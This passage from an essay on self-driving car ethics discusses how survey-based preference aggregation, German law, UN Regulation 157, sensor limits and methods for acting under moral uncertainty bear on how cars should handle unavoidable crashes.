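The third step is for speed, because a car with a split second to act cannot run 1.3 million separate models. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, once the system has summarised the voters in this way, the outcome with the highest average score is a winner under all the common voting rules, so an engineer does not have to decide which rule is best.

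The average can differ from the majority view, however. Suppose three voters consider the boy and the adult. The first gives 5 points for being a child and 1 for crossing legally, while the other two each give 1 point for being a child and 2 for crossing legally. On average, being a child is worth 2.33 points and crossing legally 1.67, so the car spares the boy. Yet two of the three voters would spare the adult, each with a probability of about 84%. The first voter's stronger preference outweighs theirs, whereas under Pölzler's relativism, only the number of people who hold a belief matters. Because the system compares the strength of preferences, it would also produce a winner, or at worst a tie, from the three groups' circular rankings, even though there would still be no majority belief.

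Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared their summary with an estimate of how the individual models would have voted, and the two agreed in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. But this tests only the averaging, not whether the models describe the voters correctly. Each voter had made only about 14 choices. In simulations with ten features, the method picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100.

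The finished system averaged the preferences of voters from all over the world and would have behaved the same everywhere, so it was not relativist either. A relativist would have to run it separately for each society, in most cases with far fewer voters.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues offer a way to learn a group's values from small samples. Their model assumes that the weights each member gives to different values come from a normal distribution centred on a "group norm", and it estimates the norm and the individual weights together. If someone has answered only a few questions, her estimated weights stay close to the group norm unless her answers suggest otherwise. The model also learns which values go together, so evidence that a person cares about infants can count as evidence that she cares about pregnant women. The researchers used it to estimate a Danish norm from 1,287 decisions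 by 99 people.

The researchers tested the model by giving it eight of each person's decisions and having it predict five more. Its accuracy improved as the number of people rose from 4 to 128. A version that treated everyone as unrelated did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers to predict a person's decisions.

A relativist carmaker could use the group norm, but someone would have to specify who belongs to the group, which can be "a country, a culture, or a region". In the prediction test, the researchers put everyone they had sampled into one group, so the model's success does not show that countries are the right groups. The norm is also an average of people's weights. If those weights follow a normal distribution, most members of the group will agree with the norm about any two outcomes. In a country with two opposed camps, the majority may disagree with the norm,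 and it may describe hardly anybody.

### Majorities and minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) object in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that Noothigattu and colleagues' averaging gives minorities less than their share. They imagine a population of two groups, each unanimous, and ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle φ between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the minority's share of the population is α, the averaged arrow lies at an angle δ from the majority's, where tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ). The minority wins a fraction δ/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

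| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most, and it can do worse still if people exaggerate. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that pull the average exactly where it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute if the two sides reach a point where neither could gain by changing its answers. Visitors to an online quiz probably do not behave like this, but campaigners might if the answers were going to control real cars.

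Pölzler's relativism is harsher on minorities than averaging is, because it implies that a minority of 30% should lose every dispute even when everybody is honest. Feffer and colleagues point out that taking the median of each weight has the same result in their model, although it removes the individual's incentive to lie. Choosing one person at random and following her preferences would give the minority a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody would gain by lying. But the result would depend largely on luck and ignore everybody else's preferences. Personal ethics settings would let members of the minority follow their own rule, but only in the cars they own.

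Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) reply in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that voting can be fair to minorities if we consider many decisions together. Under the rules they recommend, a group that makes up 30% of voters and always agrees should get its way in about 30% of decisions. One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, adds one unit of load for each decision, shared equally among the voters who supported the winning option. The next decision goes to the side whose members would then each carry the smaller total load. With 70 voters on one side and 30 on the other, the majority wins the first two decisions, and each adds 1/70 to every majority member's load. A third win would bring that load to 3/70, which is more than the 1/30 each minority member would carry after a first win, so the minority wins the third decision. After ten decisions, the majority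 has won seven and the minority three.

Chandak and colleagues tried their rules on Moral Machine data. They modeled the preferences of 197 countries and treated each country's model as one voter. They had to select outcomes that the countries disagreed about, because preferences about randomly chosen outcomes were usually very similar. In these cases, the proportional rules satisfied countries much more equally than a simple vote did. A single model trained on all the countries' data matched the simple vote's choice in 84% of rounds, so pooling the data did not produce a compromise.

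The method suits a university department that hires someone every year better than it suits car accidents. If 30% of a country would spare the adult, cars there would kill the boy in about three out of ten such crashes, and whether a particular boy lived would depend on how earlier crashes had been decided. If 10% of voters wanted cars to favour white people, the cars would do so in about a tenth of disputed crashes, unless some other principle ruled it out. A relativist who thinks the majority's beliefs determine what is right would also have to call every decision that went the minority's way wrong.

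Dong and colleagues protect minorities in a way that fits accident rules better, by letting them veto options. A group can block an option if none of its members finds it acceptable and they all prefer more than a certain share of the options to it. That share is 100% minus the group's percentage of the voters. Suppose cyclists are 30% of the voters and one of five candidate rules puts them last. If they all find that rule unacceptable and prefer the other four, they can block it, because four of five is 80%, which is more than the required 70%. If cyclists were 10% of the voters, they would need to prefer more than 90% of the options, so they could not block it. They could if there were 20 candidate rules and they preferred the other 19, which is 95%, so their safety might depend on who drew up the list. A universal right not to be put last would protect cyclists however few they were.

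### Updates and misuse

Beliefs about accidents will change, and Pölzler expects them to change fastest while self-driving cars are new. A relativist carmaker would therefore have to repeat its surveys often and update the cars to match. Where opinion is almost evenly split, the rule could change even if nobody changed their mind. If 51% of a country favours a rule, a random survey of 1,000 people will find a majority against it about one time in four. Regulators could wait for several surveys to agree before changing anything, but cars would then sometimes follow a rule that most people no longer favour, which is wrong on the relativist view.

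Frequent updates would also make tampering easier. Pölzler worries that rich people might bribe officials or carmakers to make the cars protect them and their families. If the rule changes regularly, the public will find it harder to notice an illegitimate change hidden in a routine update. A government or company could also manipulate the surveys by wording the questions to suit itself, choosing whom to ask, suppressing unwelcome results or inventing data.

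*What Should AI See?*, by Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), suggests how technical such choices could be. A car's vision software gives probabilities, for instance a 60% chance that an object is road and a 40% chance that it is a dog. If mistaking a dog for road is twice as bad as the reverse, the expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for calling the object road and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for calling it a dog, so the car should treat it as a dog. The researchers asked the public how much weight to give each kind of mistake in street scenes and received 5,045 proposals. The weights differed between men and women, and between people answering as passengers and as road users outside the car. The differences were large enough to affect how reliably the software detected pedestrians at a dangerously short distance. A company could therefore change how well its cars protect pedestrians by choosing which perspective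 to ask people to take, and few customers would notice.

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge on Germany's highest constitutional court, led a government commission on the ethics of self-driving cars. In *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, a 2019 New Yorker article by Caroline Lester, he worries about autocratic governments and imagines China wanting cars to favour people who rank higher in its social-credit system, which Lester describes as scoring citizens on their civic behaviour. Azim Shariff wants carmakers to respect cultural differences, but he told Lester that the prejudices in the survey data were a reason not to leave decisions "completely in the hands of the demos".

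If a government imposed such a rule against the wishes of most citizens, a relativist could condemn it, because the cars would no longer follow the majority's beliefs. Pölzler points out that universalism does not fully prevent this kind of misuse either, since someone can tamper with any software. A universalist company could also pick whichever moral theory best protected its customers. But Pölzler concedes that relativism increases the risk, because surveys and referendums are easier to manipulate than philosophical arguments. That seems right, since anyone can check an argument by reading it, but someone reading a survey has to trust the people who conducted it or conduct another one.

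Publishing the questions, the raw answers and the software would reduce the risk. But this would not help if a government used schools and censorship to persuade most people that citizens with low scores deserved less protection. An honest survey would then find a real majority for the rule, and by Pölzler's definition the cars would be right to follow it.

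## What law and engineering leave open

Carmakers have to obey the law, whatever philosophers conclude or majorities believe. Whether the dispute between universalists and relativists makes any difference to a car's software depends on how much the law decides, and on what the car can detect and do in the last second before a crash.

### What German law forbids

Di Fabio's commission, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), had fourteen members, among them philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Four of its twenty rules matter most for unavoidable crashes:

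- **Rule 5:** Designers should first try to prevent dilemmas, for example by improving the brakes or keeping cars to roads they can handle.
- **Rule 7:** If a car cannot avoid doing damage, it must accept harm to animals or property when this prevents injury to people.
- **Rule 8:** Choices between one human life and another depend on the situation, so nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.
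- **Rule 9:** Cars must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. Nobody may "offset" victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

The commission knew that Rule 7 could have harmful results. A car that hits a road tanker to spare a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and other property damage might cut off a city's electricity. The commission adopted the rule anyway because cars could follow it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

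Germany turned part of this into law in 2021. The government's bill, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance, with human life ranking highest.
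3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed the bill on 20 May 2021. Its amendments, listed in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), left these three conditions unchanged.

In the case of the boy and the adult, a car in Germany may not favor the boy for being young. Paulo and Kirchmair reached the same conclusion by using human rights as a tie-breaker. It is less clear whether the car may favor the adult for crossing with the signal. The government's explanation of the bill gives age, sex, and physical and mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. Crossing against a signal is an act, so it probably doesn't count as a personal characteristic. A relativist car would have to ignore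 German opinion about youth but might still be free to follow it about signals.

The ban on considering age conflicts with the Moral Machine results, in which respondents in all 130 countries favoured the young when they had to choose. It fits better with Bigman and Gray's second study, in which most Americans wanted the car to ignore age. A relativist who treated the Moral Machine responses as each society's moral standard would have to conclude that German law makes cars act wrongly in Germany.

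An engineer can simply follow the act, but it can't settle the moral question for the members of parliament who voted for it. They needed a reason to forbid weighing lives by age. The government appealed to the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, but a universalist and a relativist would explain differently why that guarantee should bind anyone.

### Whether a car may count lives

The act does not mention the number of victims. Number is not a personal characteristic, so the third condition does not rule out counting victims, and the first seems to support it. In the six-person case, swerving reduces expected deaths from 2.05 to 0.75.

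But any such rule must also respect human dignity. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The Ethics Commission took the judgment to mean that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so would treat them as mere instruments.

The commission thought that programming a car in advance might be different, because nobody knows who the victims will be. A rule that reduces every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but makes everyone safer.

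Requiring a rule to reduce everyone's risk in equal measure is demanding. Suppose a rule that minimises deaths cuts a regular passenger's yearly risk of dying from 10 in a million to 5, but cuts the risk of someone who only walks from 10 to 9. The passenger gains five times as much, so the commission's argument, taken literally, does not justify the rule. Requiring only that everyone gain something would allow it, but the pedestrian could still ask why passengers should get most of the benefit. Gogoll and Müller's argument for minimising harm faces the same difficulty, because people often know which position they are likely to be in if there is a crash.

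The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different if several people were already in immediate danger, since it then seemed reasonable to lose as few lives as possible. But the members could not agree on this and recommended further research.

In the six-person case, the answer would then depend on who the sixth person is. If she is on the pavement, Rule 9 seems to protect her because she is uninvolved. If she is the car's passenger, the commission's principles conflict. It held that nobody has a duty to die for others just because they are using a car, but also that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

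In one of the commission's examples, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by going over a cliff. A human driver could choose to risk his own death. If a programmer makes the choice, even correctly, somebody else has decided whether the passenger lives. The commission found this hard to reconcile with individual autonomy, which is why it was so reluctant to decide. In a TUM interview headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", published as *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge discussed its work.

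But even if programmers leave the choice out of the program, their code will still determine whether the car goes over the cliff or drives towards the children. The passenger would get the choice back only if she controlled a setting for it, and the children would have no say in either case.

German lawmakers have said a little more about passengers. The bill defined a "minimal-risk state" as one in which a car stops to keep other road users and third parties as safe as possible, and the Bundestag added the car's occupants. A 2022 ordinance on technical requirements adds that when lives inside and outside the car are at stake, protecting the people outside must not come second, so a car that always put its passengers first would be illegal. The ordinance does not require cars to put the people outside first, so a rule that treated both groups equally and one that favoured the people outside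 might both be lawful.

### When a car may swerve under UN rules

UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists while a person stays ready to take over. It is binding in the European Union. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a version that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. As Hölzer explains, the regulation allows a car to swerve to avoid an imminent collision only under three conditions:

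1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users.
2. It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
3. It does not force another vehicle in the target lane to slow down unmanageably.

The second condition rules out sacrificing one person to save several, which is the choice most trolley cases are about. If five people are standing beside a broken-down van in the car's lane and one person is standing in the next lane, the car may not swerve into the one to save the five. This fits the regulation's general requirements, published by the UNECE, the UN commission responsible for it. They require a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one".

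Hölzer thinks the regulation and the German act have the same objective, minimising harm, since swerving is justified only if the car can predict the result well enough. That is plausible while predictions are poor, but if they were good, the two could lead to different answers. In the six-person case, the act's first condition favours swerving, but the regulation's second condition forbids it. In this respect the regulation is closer to Hübner and White's protection of uninvolved people than to minimising expected deaths.

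The conditions are also hard to apply because a car is never certain that the next lane is empty. For example, braking might leave a 40% chance of killing someone ahead, while swerving would save that person but carry a 1% chance of hitting a motorcyclist the sensors have missed. If any chance of a second collision breaks the second condition, the car is never allowed to swerve. If a 1% chance is acceptable, someone has to decide whether 5% or 10% is too, and that decision is moral even if it appears in the software as a confidence threshold.

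Regulators also partly decide which crashes count as unavoidable. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car that is travelling v metres per second faster. Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, provided that the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement was visible for long enough. The 0.35 allows for a delay before braking, and the 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. If v is 10, the car gains 3.5 metres on the other vehicle during the delay and another 8.3 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of 11.8 metres, or 1.18 seconds. With a smaller gap, the car must still try to reduce the danger, but this provision does not require it to avoid the collision. Requiring harder braking would make some unavoidable crashes avoidable, so they would not need an accident rule.

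### One regulation, different behaviour

Regulation 157 has the same text in every country that applies it, but cars can behave differently from one country to another. The UNECE requires a car to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in, including the minimum following distance at speeds above 60 km/h. A car may also leave its lane to make way for an ambulance where national rules call for it or other drivers commonly do so.

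Hölzer asks whether cultural differences in moral judgement would mean developing a separate version of a car for each country. Cars already have to detect where they are and adjust to local traffic rules, so changing an accident rule at the border would not require a new kind of technology. That removes one practical objection to the relativist car, although somebody would still have to work out what the rule should be.

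Adapting to local practice does not make the regulation relativist. A universalist could defend the adaptation on safety grounds, because other drivers will expect the car to make way for an ambulance the way they do.

German law and the UN regulation both require cars to reduce danger, and none of the three conditions for swerving refers to age, sex or status. If more countries adopted similar rules, that would be weak evidence for universalism, because governments have other reasons to agree. A common standard makes it easier to sell the same car in many countries, and officials who negotiate together may adopt one another's solutions. A 2026 paper by the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag describes Germany as a pioneer in legislation on automated driving, so countries that later passed similar laws may have copied German law.

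Agreement between governments also doesn't show that their populations agree. Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics came from an expert commission and the constitution, and lawmakers could adopt it without surveying the public. Even if every population agreed, a relativist could say the rule was right in each society because people there happened to believe in it. Universalists have to admit that governments could all agree and still be wrong.

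The UN rules are still changing. *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (listed by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they were approved under a separate, general UN regulation on automated driving systems. Regulation 157's conditions for swerving may therefore not apply to every future car that can keep its lane.

### What the car can detect

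Current self-driving cars cannot make many of the choices in the Moral Machine. According to Hölzer, their systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, sex or social status, and cannot always detect how many people are present, for example when one pedestrian blocks the view of another. A car programmed to follow its society's moral beliefs therefore could not apply those about executives and homeless people, even where the law allowed it.

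Imperfect detection can also make cars behave differently in two countries where most people would make the same choice. In the earlier invented example, the adult gets 4 points for crossing with the signal, and the boy's youth is worth 7 points in Russia and 5 in China, so the car spares the boy in both countries. Now suppose the car is only 70% sure that the smaller figure is a child, and multiplies the points for youth by that probability. The boy gets 4.9 points in Russia and 3.5 in China. The car spares him in Russia but kills him in China, although most people in both countries would have spared him if they had known he was a child.

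Better sensors would reduce this problem, but they would not guarantee equal treatment. Hölzer describes three ways in which a car can treat people unequally without any rule telling it to:

- **Sensors:** Smaller objects are harder to detect, which puts children at a disadvantage.
- **Data:** The images used to train the software may include too few people from some groups.
- **Algorithms:** Engineers may train and test the software for average performance and never check it separately by, for example, skin tone or body size.

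A car whose accident rule ignores age could still hit more children than adults in otherwise identical situations, because it detects children later. To correct this, engineers may have to take age into account during development, by labeling the children in their training images and giving those images extra weight. The German act seems to allow this, since its ban on weighing personal characteristics applies only to the choice between lives.

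Since engineers cannot remove all such differences, Hölzer thinks policymakers must decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Universalists and relativists can disagree about that too. If a system detects adults 99% of the time and children 97% of the time, a universalist would want an argument that holds everywhere for accepting or rejecting the gap, while a relativist would want to know what people in the society think of it.

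### Braking as the default

Hölzer concludes that a car facing an unavoidable crash should by default brake rather than swerve, mainly because the results of swerving are uncertain. A swerving car may head toward people it has not detected, and other drivers may react unpredictably. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Braking in lane introduces fewer new dangers. It also avoids many of the questions that divide universalists from relativists, because the car does not need to compare the people ahead with anyone else.

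This is a good argument for cars that cannot predict the results of a swerve, and Hölzer limits it to the period before engineers can manage the uncertainty. But uncertainty alone does not make braking better. In the example of the 40% risk ahead and the 1% risk in the next lane, both outcomes are uncertain, and swerving is still much safer. Hölzer provides no crash data on how often cases like this occur.

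Hölzer also defends the proposal by arguing that dilemmas on the road will mostly result from someone breaking the law, and that it is questionable to endanger law-abiding people to save those who caused the danger. This argument does not cover Kauppinen's marathon runners, who followed a misleading sign onto the road, or a car whose brakes have failed. Moral Machine respondents had a clearly stronger preference for sparing the young than for sparing the law-abiding, though Hölzer says the two preferences were equally strong. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which Hölzer also cites, only a slight majority favoured people who obeyed the law. The surveys that found a public preference for inaction give the proposal better support.

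Braking can also shift harm onto other people. Some driverless shuttles carry standing passengers, who may fall if the vehicle stops suddenly. The German ordinance limits acceleration in these vehicles to 2.4 metres per second squared in normal service, but allows them to exceed this depending on the danger to passengers and others. If the limit applies to braking, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14.5 metres to stop within it, compared with 5.8 metres at 6 metres per second squared. If a child steps out ten metres ahead, the shuttle will hit the child unless it brakes hard enough to risk injuring several passengers. Most people would choose to brake hard, but that still decides who bears the risk.

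Hölzer works at Mercedes-Benz, but the article presents its views as Hölzer's own. A car manufacturer would probably find a braking default easier to build, test and defend in court than a rule that compares victims. This is a reason to want evidence from outside the industry, although it does not make the argument wrong.

Universalists and relativists could both accept the default, for different reasons. A universalist might think it causes the least harm given what cars can detect. A relativist could accept it only where most people believe it is right, and would have to reject it in a society that wanted cars to swerve away from five people and towards one. Cars that did this would need abilities that Hölzer thinks today's systems lack.

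### Risk in ordinary driving

A car can perfectly follow a rule to brake by default and still raise questions about who should be put at risk. When it overtakes a cyclist, for example, leaving the cyclist more room may leave less for an oncoming car. Such decisions are far more common than unavoidable crashes, and the car can carry them out much more reliably than it can guess a pedestrian's age.

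Suppose that, across a large fleet, overtaking cyclists with a gap of one metre would kill four cyclists a year. Overtaking with a gap of a metre and a half would kill two cyclists and one person in an oncoming car. Waiting until the road is clear would kill nobody but would delay each journey by half a minute. Someone who only wanted to minimise deaths would have the cars wait every time. But most people accept some risk for convenience, and they may disagree about how much of it cyclists should bear.

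Total accident figures can hide these choices. As Hölzer points out, a system that reduces crashes may still shift danger from car occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. For example, if serious injuries fell from 80 to 30 among car occupants but rose from 20 to 30 among cyclists, the total would fall by 40% while cyclists' injuries rose by half. A regulator who looked only at the total would approve the system, but the cyclists would have good reason to object.

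The law sets some limits on ordinary driving. Rule 5 of the Ethics Commission calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Regulation 157 sets exact minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car must stay at least 1.5 seconds, or 20.8 metres, behind the vehicle in front, and a lorry or bus must stay at least 2.2 seconds, or 30.6 metres, behind. When a car has to give way, the German ordinance generally requires it to stay more than three seconds from a collision with whoever has priority.

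Legal and engineering rules mostly set minimum standards, so a manufacturer can choose to be more careful. A universalist company might decide that no cyclist anywhere should face more than a certain risk for the sake of a passenger's convenience. Its cars would leave cyclists more room on icy roads in Norway than on dry roads in Spain, to keep the risk below the same limit. A relativist company would want to know how much risk people in each country think is acceptable. The Moral Machine survey didn't measure this, because its questions were about whom a car should kill, not how long a passenger should wait behind a bicycle. Krügel and Uhl asked a more relevant question, but only in Germany.

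Where driverless cars are allowed to operate also affects who is at risk. The German act allows them only in areas the authorities have approved. In its explanation in the Deutscher Bundestag's bill, the government suggests that some places, such as level crossings without barriers, may be unsuitable. It gives driverless shuttle buses as an example of the vehicles it has in mind and assumes that private citizens will not own such vehicles in the foreseeable future. Hölzer warns that people often wrongly assume a car that drives itself well in one environment will do so everywhere. After a fatal crash in China, the government there told carmakers not to advertise driver-assistance systems as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving".

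A car approved for a few districts of Munich cannot drive into another country the way Pölzler's car drives from Russia into China. For now, a relativist company would more likely adapt its cars when it applied to operate in a new area. Before any cars reached the road, the authorities there could ask how the cars would treat cyclists.

They could also check afterwards whether cyclists were in more danger than before. The German act requires operators to store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. Combined with police and hospital records, these data could show added danger that the car's collision records alone might miss. Local people could then judge the risks the cars actually impose on them, rather than an imagined choice between a boy and an adult.

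## Choosing a rule while unsure which moral theory is true

A universalist engineer might find Leben's Rawlsian rule somewhat more convincing than minimising expected deaths but still doubt it. If the law leaves the choice to her, she needs a way of deciding that takes her doubts into account.

### Weighing theories by their probability

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend that she treat moral uncertainty the way people commonly treat uncertainty about facts. She first gives each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how confident she is that the theory is true, and the credences must add up to 1. She also needs each option's choiceworthiness on each theory, a score for how strongly the theory recommends it. She multiplies each of an option's scores by her credence in the theory and adds the results to get the option's expected choiceworthiness,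 C₁S₁ + C₂S₂ + …, where C₁, C₂ and so on are her credences and S₁, S₂ and so on are the scores. She then picks the option with the highest total.

Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim brought this approach into the debate about self-driving cars in 2017. Bogosian proposed it for machines in general in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017).

One might object that a true moral theory is necessarily true, so there is no chance involved as there is with dice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that mathematical truths are necessary too, yet people can sensibly bet on them. For example, someone who has not worked out the 1,000th decimal digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7.

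They also describe a woman who is sure that she must not eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she lacks facts about what chickens experience or is unsure what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different methods, she would have to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

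In the six-person case, suppose the engineer has a credence of 0.4 in minimising harm and 0.6 in Leben's rule. The obvious score for an option is minus its expected deaths if the theory is minimising harm, and the lowest survival chance it gives anyone if the theory is Leben's rule. She could also rescale each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1.

| | Minimising harm (credence 0.4) | Leben's rule (credence 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
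|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, raw scores | −2.05 | 0.60 | −0.46 |
| Swerve, raw scores | −0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Stay, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Swerve, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The car swerves under the raw scores but stays on course under the rescaled ones, even though the engineer's moral beliefs are the same in both calculations. Under the raw scores, it would swerve even if she thought there was only an 8% chance that minimising harm is the right theory.

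### Putting two theories on one scale

The raw scores have some basis. When only one person is in danger, raising her chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the score on either theory, so it seems natural to treat the theories as agreeing about such cases. But harm minimisation adds up everyone's risk and Leben's rule uses only one person's, so harm minimisation tends to count for more on this scale as the number of people in the crash rises.

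The engineer could instead treat the theories as agreeing about a group of n people who all have the same chance of survival and become safer by the same amount. She would then have to divide the harm-minimising scores by n. In the six-person case, the car swerves if n is 8 or less and stays if n is 9 or more. Neither theory gives her a reason to prefer one value of n to another.

MacAskill and colleagues find the same difficulty with two versions of utilitarianism, one based on total well-being and the other on average well-being. The total version determines the answer to almost every real question about population if we treat the two as agreeing about a world with one inhabitant, but the average version does if we treat them as agreeing about a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

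Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are meaningless, and Derek Parfit called the problem "fatal". MacAskill and colleagues think comparisons are often possible. In their view, choiceworthiness is a real property that acts have in some amount, much as objects have mass. A theory on which each death is ten times as bad would then differ from ordinary harm minimisation, even though both rank every option in the same order. The engineer would have to divide her credence among these versions, using the same kinds of argument and intuition she uses elsewhere in ethics. This explains what the comparison means but gives her little help in making it, since few people have any idea how much credence the tenfold version deserves.

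In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) would base comparisons on the content of the theories, including the deeper claims that support their scores. That might help here, because harm minimisation and Leben's rule both start from the value of survival. But Leben's rule also rests on a claim about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and it is unclear what that claim implies about n.

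If no comparison is possible, the engineer can still try to give each theory equal influence. The 0-to-1 rescaling does this, and Ted Lockhart proposed it as a principle of fairness between theories. Andrew Sepielli objects that it is arbitrary to equalise the distance between the best and worst options when one could equalise the distance between the best and the average.

Rescaling within each decision also hides how much is at stake. If swerving prevented only 0.01 expected deaths, it would still score 1 on harm minimisation and staying would still score 0.

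MacAskill and colleagues show that rescaling over all possible acts instead gives too much weight to theories that sort nearly every act into "permitted" or "forbidden". Suppose a woman has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lies and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. On a common 0-to-1 scale, a lie is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second. Under this rescaling, she therefore should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

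Their alternative is variance voting, which adjusts the scores so that they are equally spread out on every theory. It subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores, then divides by the standard deviation. This shrinks the scores more for a theory that puts most acts at one extreme or the other, because its spread is large for its range. They prove that variance voting is the only method that gives theories equal say under two precise definitions of "equal say". They also tentatively favor calculating the spread over only the options in the current decision, because nobody can survey all possible acts. Calculated this way, variance voting also hides differences in stakes.

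With two theories and two options, variance voting gives the same answer as Lockhart's method, and the car stays.

### Following the likeliest theory, or voting

A simpler policy is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true, so that the engineer never has to compare scores. But the decision can then depend on how she counts theories. Leben has published two versions of his rule, which differ in how they break ties. Suppose she splits her credence of 0.6 in the rule between them, 0.35 for the current version and 0.25 for the earlier one. Harm minimisation, at 0.4, then becomes her likeliest theory, so the car now swerves in the six-person case, even though both versions of Leben's rule would keep it in its lane.

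She can avoid this by asking which option is most likely to be right. Staying is right on both versions of Leben's rule, so its probability of being right is 0.6 however she counts them. This policy still ignores how serious a mistake each option would be if it were wrong.

Suppose the car can also swerve gently, which would give each of the five a 92% chance of survival and the sixth person a 58% chance. Expected deaths would be 0.82, nearly as few as with a full swerve, and the lowest survival chance would be 58%, nearly as high as with staying on course. The gentle swerve comes second on both theories, so the engineer can be certain it is not the best option, but it still seems the sensible choice.

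| Method | Stay | Gentle swerve | Full swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw scores | −0.46 | 0.02 | 0 | Gentle swerve |
| Expected choiceworthiness, rescaled 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.40 | Gentle swerve |
| Variance voting | −0.01 | 0.54 | −0.53 | Gentle swerve |
| Option most likely to be right | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | Stay |
| Borda rule | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | Stay |

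The Borda rule treats theories as voters who rank the options. On each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and the engineer weights these scores by her credence in each theory. Because the rule uses only rankings, it ignores how close the gentle swerve comes to first place on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it only for theories that provide nothing more than a ranking. A common complaint about the rule in elections is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, but this does not worry them because theories are not agents and cannot vote strategically.

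A more serious problem for cars is that the result depends on how one counts the options. In one of their examples, a woman facing a runaway trolley can flick a switch, push a man onto the track or do nothing. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories. Flicking the switch wins with 50 points against 40 for doing nothing. If the switch can move left or right with the same effect, doing nothing gets 60 points and wins. A car can swerve by countless slightly different amounts, so it would face this problem constantly.

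The remedy is to give each option a size and divide that size when the option is split. But someone has to choose the sizes, and an engineer who measures swerves by steering angle may get a different answer from one who measures them by where the car ends up.

The choice can also change when a rejected option disappears. In another example, a manager has three candidates, A, B and C, and three moral views about whom to hire:

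- With 30% credence, the order is A, B, C.
- With 30%, it is B, C, A.
- With 40%, it is C, A, B.

The Borda rule selects C, but if A is removed, B beats C by 60% to 40%. Similarly, a car using this rule might brake instead of swerving left because a cyclist had blocked a path to the right that the car was not going to take.

### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain over many decisions and then vote. If a simple majority decided everything, the 60 delegates for Leben's rule would have no reason to offer the other 40 anything. Bostrom therefore added that delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, even though the option with the most votes actually wins.

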